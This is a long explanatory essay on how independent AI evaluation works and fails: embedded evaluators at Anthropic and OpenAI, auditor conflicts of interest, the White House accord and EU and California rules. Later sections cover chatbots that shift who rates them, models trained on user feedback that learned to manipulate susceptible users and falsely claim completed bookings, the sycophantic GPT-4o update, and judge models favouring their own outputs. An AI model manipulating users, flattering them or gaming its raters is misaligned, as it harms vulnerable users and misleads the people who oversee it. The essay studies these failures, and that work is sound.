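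In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let evaluators work inside their companies, an arrangement Anthropic calls embedded evaluation. An embedded evaluator can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and question employees.

Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic pays for the evaluations directly, under a client-pays model. In the same announcement, it said that pooled or government money would be better but was not yet available, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and earns money by helping other businesses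 deploy AI. A damaging report on Claude could therefore cost Accenture more than the evaluation contract. The arrangement is too new for anyone to know whether these interests affect Accenture's verdicts.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, joined in October. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal systems. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic cannot veto METR's published risk analysis. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. METR could therefore publish a critical verdict but have to leave out some of the evidence for it.

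OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that outside evaluators would get the same level of access as employees. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for a pilot. The pilot appears much more restrictive than Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, with agreed limits on what they can see, to investigate whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them or their successors. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

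Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four organisations credible and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. But he argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. When evaluation is voluntary, the developer can decide how much of it to accept.

Apollo negotiated one useful protection, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). If OpenAI withholds an important set of records, Apollo can at least tell readers that its conclusions don't cover them. Evaluators haven't always had this freedom. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the post.

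Governments also evaluate models. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are publicly funded, but developers have mostly given them access voluntarily. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for federal reviews of the most capable models. The government kept the framework confidential, and *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. Until outsiders can read its terms, they can't tell how much say developers have in these reviews.

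### Why free access can still create dependence

METR had a policy in 2025 of not taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they gave it free access to models and computing credits. An evaluator with this policy still depends on developers, because a nonprofit that exists to evaluate the most advanced models can't do much of its work if their developers deny it access. Its donors may then lose interest, and its researchers may leave for somewhere with better access.

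An accounting firm that loses a client can look for another among thousands of companies. An evaluator of frontier models has perhaps half a dozen developers to work with, so each one matters more to it.

A developer can also punish an evaluator without refusing access. It can provide the model a week later, withhold the version without safety filters, or answer fewer questions. METR noted in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time and with only simple supporting software. There is no evidence that OpenAI was punishing METR, and it may have been in a hurry for commercial reasons, but outsiders would find it hard to tell punishment from haste.

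Control over scope can matter more than the choice of evaluator. Suppose a model has ten serious problems, and only four fall within the agreed scope. A strict evaluator who catches 90% of the problems in scope finds

0.9 × 4 = 3.6

of them on average. A mediocre evaluator who catches only half but can look anywhere finds five. A developer that sets a narrow scope can therefore hire the strictest evaluator available and still get a fairly clean report.

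Developers also depend on evaluators. Only a few evaluators have an established reputation, and a developer that suddenly excluded one of them after a critical report would attract attention. This protects well-known organisations more than new ones.

### METR's disagreement with Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its own models and has invited METR to review several of these reports. The reviews are a test of whether an evaluator that relies on a developer for access will criticise that developer publicly.

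Anthropic's February 2026 report had a section on the risks of AI systems automating AI research. METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, because a model can be safe even when the argument for its safety is poor. But a developer that relies on such an argument has less reason to be confident than its report suggests.

METR based its verdict partly on evidence that other critics didn't have. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. Anthropic had also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR tried to mark where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence, so readers could tell which parts they had to take on trust.

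METR was more favourable about Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

Anthropic continued to work with METR and later gave it much greater access. This is good evidence that access doesn't always stop an evaluator from criticizing a developer, and that Anthropic was willing to keep working with a critic. It's weaker evidence about the industry, because a developer that expects harsh criticism may never invite the reviewer. Anthropic's transparency has also had limits. In an earlier review, in 2025, METR asked the company to confirm several assumptions its assessment depended on, but METR couldn't publish the answers at the time.

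METR could publish its disagreement, but it had no power to make Anthropic rewrite the report or delay a model. Any consequences depended on how Anthropic, its customers and governments responded.

### What the White House accord requires

The leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026. They were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The accord sets out four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

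1. The company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and poor alignment during training and use, and tries to make sure they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they found.

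The third commitment, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", which is a narrower question than whether those controls are sufficient. If a developer decides to test for only two kinds of cyberattack and runs both tests correctly, its auditor could truthfully report that the controls worked, even though the model might be dangerous in a third way.

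The signatories did not set any dates until December. Stan reported that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and should aim to have held its first board committee meeting. So companies are supposed to hire their auditors up to a month before they finish the standards the auditors will use. There is no deadline for completing the audits.

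The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of Congress later turning the commitments into law.

In *Schellman CEO*, published in Fortune, Desai (2026) argues that the accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells assessments of this kind and could benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. Her criticism of the wording is still correct, because nothing in the four commitments would prevent an evaluator from auditing controls it had helped a company design.

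Another commentator from the auditing business similarly argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that, without common rules, careful auditors may lose business to others who do less for a lower price. The commentator has a commercial interest, but the worry is reasonable because competition made vehicle inspections more lenient in New York State and Chile.

The commitments also don't require companies to publish their auditors' findings. The auditors report to the board committee, so that committee's independence matters. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for example, controls most of the company's votes and so can decide who sits on its board. A committee of Meta directors could be formally independent of management even if every member owed him their seat.

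### How Europe and California approach it

The European Union has a more detailed code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the models that pose the greatest risks. Signatories promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models. The two main exceptions are when a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, and when the developer searched early enough but couldn't find a qualified evaluator.

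The second exception is a sensible response to a shortage of experts, but it also gives developers some reason not to search hard for evaluators. The code limits this by suggesting that developers keep a public call for applicants open for 20 working days. A developer that still has no evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The code also calls for evaluators who do not depend on the developer and are free to reach their own conclusions, which is more than the accord specifies. But the developer still chooses the evaluator, so the code does little to stop it from choosing the most lenient of several independent organisations. Meta declined to sign the code, although it later signed the accord.

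In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, instead requires large developers to disclose how they use outside assessments, so a developer can comply by reporting that it made very little use of them.

Under another California bill, SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the state would license private organisations to certify AI models, and developers that obtained a certificate would get some protection against lawsuits. This might have persuaded developers to accept stricter checks than they would otherwise choose. But if several licensed organisations could grant the same protection, a developer would have a strong incentive to choose the most lenient one. The state would then need to check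 the certifiers' work and revoke the licences of those that were too lenient.

### Proposals for more independent auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose several rules that would make AI auditors less dependent on developers:

- Auditors would disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit.
- They would work under standard terms, so that a company couldn't look for one willing to accept a narrower scope or less evidence.
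- People moving between developers and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait through a cooling-off period.
- The industry would urgently explore ways to pay auditors that made them less dependent on the companies they audit.

A related safeguard is to limit how much of an auditor's revenue can come from one client. Several of the paper's many co-authors work at evaluators such as METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could get more work if developers adopted its recommendations.

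Standard terms would probably help most with scope. If every auditor had to cover the same main risks and had the same right to confidential records, a company would gain less by shopping around for an auditor. It could still look for one who was easily satisfied, so Brundage and colleagues also want a body modelled on the PCAOB to hold auditors to account.

Payment through a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment, would stop a developer from withholding the fee after a critical report. But the fund doesn't achieve much if each developer can still choose its auditor, because an auditor is paid only when a developer picks it. The fund would also need directors whom the developers didn't choose.

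Even an independent auditor can't find everything. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, ranging from today's best practice to audits that could rule out significant deception by the company. They think the two highest levels aren't yet feasible. Better rules on independence would make auditors more willing to report what they find, but wouldn't necessarily enable them to tell when a company is hiding something.

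### A voluntary standard and its gaps

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. The standard's checklist covers, among other things, whether the developer controls the evaluator and whether anyone on the evaluation team also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the checklist is too easy to pass. The employment question covers only people who work for the evaluator and the developer at the same time, so it misses someone who left the developer last month or hopes to join it next month. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

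Bak-Coleman notes that one member of a team that assessed Anthropic in 2026 was discussing a job there, but the team could still truthfully answer "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman also cites a researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating an OpenAI model. These cases show that the checklist misses potential conflicts, but they don't show that anyone changed a finding. The criticism about the job talks relies on the assessment's own published disclosures, so readers could take that conflict into account.

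The standard is also weak on competitors. It requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's shareholding, but its rule against financial control mentions only the company under evaluation. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns a stake, the danger is that Goodfire will be too harsh on OpenAI rather than too lenient. Nothing in the public announcements suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but OpenAI could use the connection to dismiss an unwelcome finding even if it was correct.

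Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard can't address evaluators' hope of future access. An evaluator can disclose last year's consulting fee much more easily than a worry that the developer won't invite it back. A contract that guaranteed access for several years, whatever the evaluator found, would deal with that worry more directly.

### Few experts and valuable secrets

All of these rules are harder to apply when few people can do the work. Suppose an evaluator has 20 staff, ten of whom left a developer within the last two years, two from each of five developers. A two-year cooling-off period that covers only a person's former employer would exclude two people from each evaluation of those developers. If the rule also covered competitors, as Bak-Coleman's criticism might suggest, it would exclude all ten every time. The narrower rule keeps more staff available, but it lets them evaluate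 rivals of a company they recently left and may still own shares in.

A limit on revenue from one client has a similar problem. If an evaluator earned all its income in equal parts from the six companies in the accord, each would provide

1/6 ≈ 16.7%

of its revenue. A limit of 15% would therefore prevent anyone from specialising entirely in these companies. Large consulting firms would meet it easily. Accenture earns about $70 billion a year, so even if Anthropic paid it $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of its revenue.

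Accenture wouldn't necessarily be stricter than a small nonprofit. The Accenture staff who evaluate Anthropic could depend heavily on that one client, as Arthur Andersen's Houston office did on Enron. A useful limit on that dependence would have to apply to the team or business unit as well as the whole firm.

People who work on AI evaluation disagree about whether audits are limited more by a lack of experts or a lack of access. Some have argued that developers would willingly use more outside auditors if competent ones existed, others that developers were sharing too little for anyone to do a proper audit. Events in autumn 2026 give some support to the second view, since METR and Apollo could each send people to work at Anthropic's and OpenAI's offices once the companies opened them. But METR is evaluating both companies, and all six companies in the accord are supposed to hire an auditor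 by the same date. The shortage of experts could easily become the main problem as more developers take part. AI tools can help evaluators do more, but using a tool from the company under review would give that company a role in its own oversight.

Developers also have good reasons to be careful about whom they let in. An embedded evaluator may see unreleased models, security weaknesses and research worth billions of dollars, and may see a competitor's secrets the following month. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a digital key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they systematically probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but a developer could reasonably ask whether a small nonprofit can protect itself from a hostile government.

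Having evaluators work on the developer's premises and equipment reduces the risk of leaks. It also lets the developer see what the evaluators look at and decide which records are available, which makes surprise checks difficult. Assigning evaluators at random is a security risk, because a company can't safely share its most valuable secrets with an evaluator it doesn't know.

A public body could reduce this conflict by vetting a group of evaluators for security in advance and assigning one to each developer at random. Developers could be allowed to object, but only for a specific security reason that the body could check. A developer that could reject evaluators without explanation would probably use its better knowledge of them to remove the strictest, as brokerage firms seem to have done with arbitrators.

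### AI money in the 2026 elections

Laws could take the choice of auditor away from developers, so developers have a strong interest in who writes the laws. In August 2025 a group of technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It favours light national rules over separate state laws, and it said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money.

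One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress. Meta also set up its own political groups and by February 2026 had committed about $65 million to them, mostly for state elections.

Anthropic spent on the other side in February 2026, when it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, run the group. Critics of Anthropic argue that regulation could also help the company by burdening its smaller rivals. Whatever Anthropic's motive, both sides are trying to influence who will oversee them.

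Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump. A year later Brockman signed the White House accord on OpenAI's behalf. There is no evidence that the donation affected the accord's terms, and five other companies signed the same text.

The money doesn't guarantee results. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman concluded in 2018 from 49 field experiments that campaign contact and advertising in US general elections persuaded almost nobody on average. They found effects in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates and can't rely on party labels. Super PACs often concentrate on primaries for this reason.

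Spending may also influence politicians it doesn't target. Fairshake, a super PAC backed by cryptocurrency companies and Andreessen Horowitz, spent about $40 million in 2024 against Senator Sherrod Brown, a prominent critic of the industry, who lost. Many other things could explain his defeat, but other politicians could become more cautious without knowing the cause. Similarly, a state legislator who has seen AI companies' money spent against Bores may decide not to sponsor a bill on compulsory audits.

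## AI systems that shape the pool of human raters

AI developers usually choose their evaluators, but a chatbot can also change who judges it without anyone intending this. Developers use ratings from ordinary users to train new versions and to decide which version to release. People who dislike a chatbot tend to stop using it, and so stop rating it.

### How approval can rise while the answers stay the same

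Suppose a chatbot has two equally large groups of users. One group approves of 80% of its answers and the other approves of 40%, so overall approval is 60%. Each month, 90% of the first group and 70% of the second keep using it. After six months, the shares still there are

0.9^6 ≈ 53% and 0.7^6 ≈ 12%.

The first group now makes up about 82% of users, and overall approval is

(0.53 × 80% + 0.12 × 40%) / (0.53 + 0.12) ≈ 73%.

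This is a selection effect, since no answer has improved and no user has changed their mind. It resembles the one that left mostly lenient auditors in office, except that here the strict overseers left on their own.

New users limit the effect but don't remove it. Enthusiasts stay for 10 months on average and critics for about 3.3, so if equal numbers from each group join every month, enthusiasts end up as three-quarters of all users and approval settles at 70%.

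This can mislead a developer who is choosing between versions. Suppose another version has 65% approval in both groups and keeps 85% of each group's users from month to month. Its approval starts higher than the original's, and after six months it has kept 38% of its users, against 32% for the original. But by then approval is 65% for the new version and 73% for the original, so a developer who looked only at ratings would keep the original, even though more of its users had left.

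Users can also leave the rater pool while still using the product, by no longer pressing the feedback buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that people seldom used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a coding assistant. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) reports that satisfied and dissatisfied users click such buttons more often than neutral ones. When so few people rate, a small change in who does could noticeably shift the average rating.

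### Incentives that a training method can hide or reveal

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a learning system's inputs, such as its users, caused by the system's own behaviour. Such a shift isn't always bad. A working collision warning makes drivers brake, which prevents the crashes it predicts.

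The main example is a news recommender that its developer scores on how well it predicts users' clicks. The score can rise because the predictions get better, as the developer wanted, or because the remaining users are easier to predict.

Whether a system learns to exploit this depends on how its developer trains it. Krueger and colleagues use four terms for an incentive:

- It is present if the behaviour would improve the system's score.
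- It is hidden if the system wouldn't learn the behaviour more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and training.
- It is revealed if the system would learn the behaviour, given enough of both.
- It is pursued if the system actually behaves that way.

In the news example, a recommender has an incentive to drive people away whenever some types of user are easier to predict than others. The incentive can stay hidden from a recommender that learns only from the current click, because that training ignores later departures. Comparing recommenders after a month of use could reveal it. Even then, a recommender might not act on the incentive, perhaps because predicting which articles would make people leave is too hard.

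Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests of whether a training method reveals such an incentive. In one, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so predicting zero minimizes the expected error on the current step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes trivial to predict. A prediction just over 0.5 adds about 0.5² = 0.25 to the expected squared error now. If the other number normally has a variance of 1, the expected squared error on the next step then falls by 1.

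The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a system plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. Only the current round counts in training, so the system should learn to defect. A system that cooperates fails the test, because it is giving up reward now to improve its own future conditions.

Systems trained with ordinary methods nearly always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system at once, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies their settings. With large populations, the systems often failed both tests, even though the task and scoring hadn't changed. A copy that happened to make its own future easier scored better at the next comparison, so the method copied it. Failures were more common when comparisons were frequent.

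When a developer tries several chatbot versions on users and keeps the one with the best monthly ratings, the comparison favours versions whose critics have left and no longer give ratings. This is true even if each version learned only from feedback on individual answers.

Like population-based training, a simple method called Q-learning can fail. Although it too was set to count only the current round, it cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It seldom changed its move, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the previous round too. This made cooperation look more rewarding than it was.

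### Why context swapping failed in the simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. Several systems train in separate copies of the same environment and move to a different copy at every step. A system that makes its environment easier then gains nothing, because the next system to arrive gets the benefit. Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception occurred when populations were small and comparisons were very frequent, where systems still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

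They also simulated a news recommender. Readers became more loyal when the top article interested them and less loyal when it didn't, and seeing a topic at the top always increased their interest in it. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner but also changed the user base faster. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained this way had shifted their users further than equally accurate ones trained normally.

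Context swapping didn't work here, probably because it only removes the reward for changing the user base. A recommender that shows people what most readers click will still drive away readers with other tastes as a side effect, whichever copy of the environment it is in. If that is the reason, a developer could remove every incentive to select raters and still end up with a pool that the system has selected.

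The simulation shows that a routine change in training method can make users shift more. It can't measure how much users shift on real platforms, because its rules guaranteed that they would shift.

### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, had already studied how user groups shrink, without assuming that the system has any incentive to shrink them. In their model, the size of each group follows

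users next round = users now × share who stay + new users,

and the share who stay falls as the system makes more errors for that group. A system that minimises its average error gives the most weight to the largest group, so a group that shrinks gets worse service and shrinks further. In one simulation, two groups started with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Chance alone gave one of them slightly fewer users, and after 500 rounds it had almost disappeared. The earlier retention example leaves this out, because approval within each group stays fixed.

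*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from about 410 million interactions on a large commercial music platform. Close to half of the listeners who mostly played niche music left (did nothing on the platform for 30 days in a row), compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. The niche listeners may have left for reasons other than poor recommendations, but once they left, they could no longer correct the recommendations.

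Competition between AI systems can split the pool of human raters. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) describe an "overspecialization trap", in which each system learns only from the people who choose it. They prove that when habit drives at least half of users' choices, a system can fit its own users perfectly while serving everyone else arbitrarily badly, even if some model would suit the whole population.

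*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to politics. It draws on an experiment with 1,884 Americans in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The researchers trained pairs of initially identical models on simulated feedback, 90% of it from Democrats for one model and 90% from Republicans for the other. Depending on the type of model, the two models in each pair gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree.

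These figures probably exaggerate what happens now, because no major chatbot is known to have such a one-sided audience. Törnberg and colleagues also haven't tested whether users would notice the differences and switch, which would have to happen for the models to keep drifting apart.

A developer may find it hard to tell from its own data whether its raters have changed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied how conversations with Claude might disempower users, for example by distorting their beliefs or making personal decisions for them. Such conversations became more common in the feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, couldn't determine why. Newer models might have behaved differently, users might have come to trust AI more, or different people might have started sending feedback.

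### Treating susceptible users differently

A system can also get better ratings from the raters it already has. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful temptations, such as drug use. Some users would reward the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, while the rest would reward sensible advice.

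The model learned to use background information to distinguish susceptible users from the others. It encouraged the susceptible users and gave the others appropriate advice, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. The model didn't need to be told that these users were gullible, since other differences in their descriptions worked too. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change in the model trained with 2% susceptible users, presumably because the tests didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

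Here the model exploits differences within the pool without changing its membership. Susceptible users are 2% of the pool both before and after training, and the model gains by giving them different answers. In the retention example, by contrast, everyone gets the same answers as before, and approval rises only because critics leave. A panel with fixed membership would correct the problem in the retention example, but it wouldn't stop a model from treating susceptible members differently if it could recognise them.

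The two problems could occur together if users who get the answers they want also stay longer. Suppose 99% of the susceptible users stay each month and only 90% of the others do. After a year, the susceptible share has grown from 2% to

(0.02 × 0.99^12) / (0.02 × 0.99^12 + 0.98 × 0.9^12) ≈ 6%.

Williams and colleagues didn't test this, and all their users were simulated. In a related study of real users, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual.

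Williams and colleagues tried two fixes, with mixed results. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. The filtering stopped a booking assistant from falsely claiming to have made a reservation, but the assistant learned to discourage users from booking.

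### The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced their anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further training signal for a model update. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. A small number of users tried the update before release and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the users' response.

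Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) also report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that, according to four employees, users in the trial were more likely to come back to this version every day. How often people returned had become an important measure at OpenAI by then.

Both accounts describe a model that learned to please its existing raters. Neither reports that the model changed who rated it, and a short trial in which the company decides who gets which version leaves little time for that. The episode is therefore closer to the simulated therapist than to the retention example, although the flattery here was obvious to much of the public and not confined to a small group of susceptible users. OpenAI, not the model, decided whose opinion would count when it favoured the trial users over its expert testers.

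Changes in the pool of raters may have mattered more later. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered users less, and some people complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. By then, the people judging ChatGPT presumably included many who had stayed because they liked its earlier manner. Such a group would judge a less flattering model more harshly than a random group of people would, but nobody has published the data needed to check.

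After the April episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even if user trials went well. This change gives more weight to overseers whose role doesn't depend on liking the product. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some models early, which could bring the selection problem back, because people who volunteer to try a new chatbot probably like chatbots more than most people do.

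### Has any system chosen its raters deliberately?

Nobody appears to have shown that a deployed AI system deliberately selected the people who rate it. The strongest evidence from real products is that some groups leave more often than others, which can happen without the system trying to select its raters.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) use "intent" only for behaviour that comes from something like reasoning or planning about how it will affect the system's objective. A system can also have an incentive to influence people and never act on it, or can influence them by accident.

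A developer could test for this by training two copies of a chatbot. For one copy, the developer would keep collecting ratings from people who had stopped using it, so driving critics away wouldn't improve its score. For the other, only current users' ratings would count. If only the second copy learned to put critics off, that would be good evidence that it did so because losing them raised its score. It wouldn't show that the chatbot had planned this, because population-based training can produce the same result by copying whichever versions score well.

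The closest evidence so far concerns influence over raters who stay in the pool. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, models sometimes wrote reasoning that accepted deceiving users, supposedly for the users' own good. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Nobody has caught a deployed system selecting its raters, but this is only mildly reassuring because companies disclose little about whose feedback they use and how. If a system did select its raters, their ratings would mislead the developer in the same way whether or not the selection was deliberate.

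### Ways to keep critics in the pool

A developer could invite a random sample of new chatbot users to join a panel, and pay them to keep rating the chatbot even if they would otherwise stop. In the retention example, a complete panel would report 60% approval every month.

Real panels lose members, probably not at random. In a survey of AI chatbot users, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 81% of those who finished the questionnaire were daily users, compared with 29% of those who stopped partway. If the panel kept all its enthusiasts but only half its critics, it would report about 67%, which removes only about half of the error. A panel of users also misses people who never signed up, perhaps because of what they had heard about the product. Adding some members from the general public would help.

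Following up the people who leave is probably cheaper, because the developer can survey a small random sample of them. In the example, the 32% of original users who remain approve of 73% of answers, while the 68% who left approved of about 54%. Together they give

0.32 × 73% + 0.68 × 54% ≈ 60%.

Surveying former users provides a check on the ratings from current users. But angry former users may ignore the survey, so the developer would need to pay enough to get most of the sample to reply.

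If the developer knows which group each user belongs to, it can reweight the ratings without recruiting new raters, counting the remaining critics more heavily until each group has its original share. This restores the 60% approval rate only if the critics who stayed are typical of those who left. If the remaining critics approve of 55% of answers because the harshest have left, the reweighted rate is 67.5%. Reweighting also can't recover the views of a group that has left completely.

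Hashimoto and colleagues tested a method that works without information about which group each user belongs to, by giving extra weight to the examples the system handles worst. They recruited people to type tweets in African-American English or standard American English using different autocomplete systems, then asked whether they would keep using them. In a simulation based on the answers, the method raised the share of the African-American English group who stayed each round from 70% to 85%, with only a slight loss for the other group. If the number of new users per round stayed constant, the African-American English group would eventually double in size, because its members would stay for an average of 6.7 rounds instead of 3.3.

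The method could backfire with chatbot ratings. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that it can't easily distinguish a neglected minority from people who give bad feedback on purpose. A chatbot that refuses to help with fraud will have some very dissatisfied users, and its developer shouldn't give their ratings more weight.

When users have split between rival systems, developers could pool the users' feedback. In a small experiment by Törnberg and colleagues, full pooling cut the share of questions on which paired models disagreed from 31.9% to 3.8%. But competing companies have little reason to share such data. Narang and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead learn about users it doesn't have by querying a rival's model, but this works only if the rival serves those users well.

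Raters whom the developer recruits separately from its users offer the most direct protection, because a chatbot can't drive them away by being unpleasant to use. They are also harder to target because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will score its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. But the developer still chooses these raters and could drop the strict ones. Paid raters may also misjudge what users need, since they don't have to live with the results of bad medical advice, for example.

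This protection weakens if the raters talk to the model themselves, because what they write can reveal who they are. Developers could avoid this by having raters score finished conversations between the model and other people. Those raters would see a flattering answer much as an outsider would, but would find it harder to judge whether months of flattery had harmed the person who received it.

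## AI systems judged by related models or with tools they helped build

A judge model scores AI outputs in place of a human rater. It can be strict without risking a fee or a career, but it may share the preferences and blind spots of the model it is judging, and sometimes the two are the same model.

An AI system can influence its own evaluation by three routes:

- It scores its own answers. The developer chooses the judge, and the model's influence comes through the scores it gives.
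- A related model scores its answers. The judge may belong to the same family, or one of the two may have learned from text that the other wrote. The developer chooses here too, sometimes without knowing about the connection.
- It helps to build or repair the tests it will face. The developer decides to use the model for this work, but the model then chooses how to fix each fault, and people may not check every change.

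Developers can also go opinion shopping. They can easily try five judge models and publish the most favorable scores without having to disclose the others.

### Measuring self-preference

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to score its own or its family's outputs higher than their quality warrants. It is hard to detect without knowing how good the outputs are, because a judge that always prefers its own answers may be writing the best ones.

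In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from four developers on 620 questions that US physicians had submitted to a medical platform. Every model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model wrote each one. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but this is not necessarily extreme favouritism, because the other judges also ranked Opus 5 first overall. Qwen 3.8 27B, one of the weakest models in the group, preferred its own answer in only 18.8% of comparisons, which was still a higher ranking than the other judges gave it.

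Ansari and colleagues therefore compared how different judges ranked the same answer:

rank bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model.

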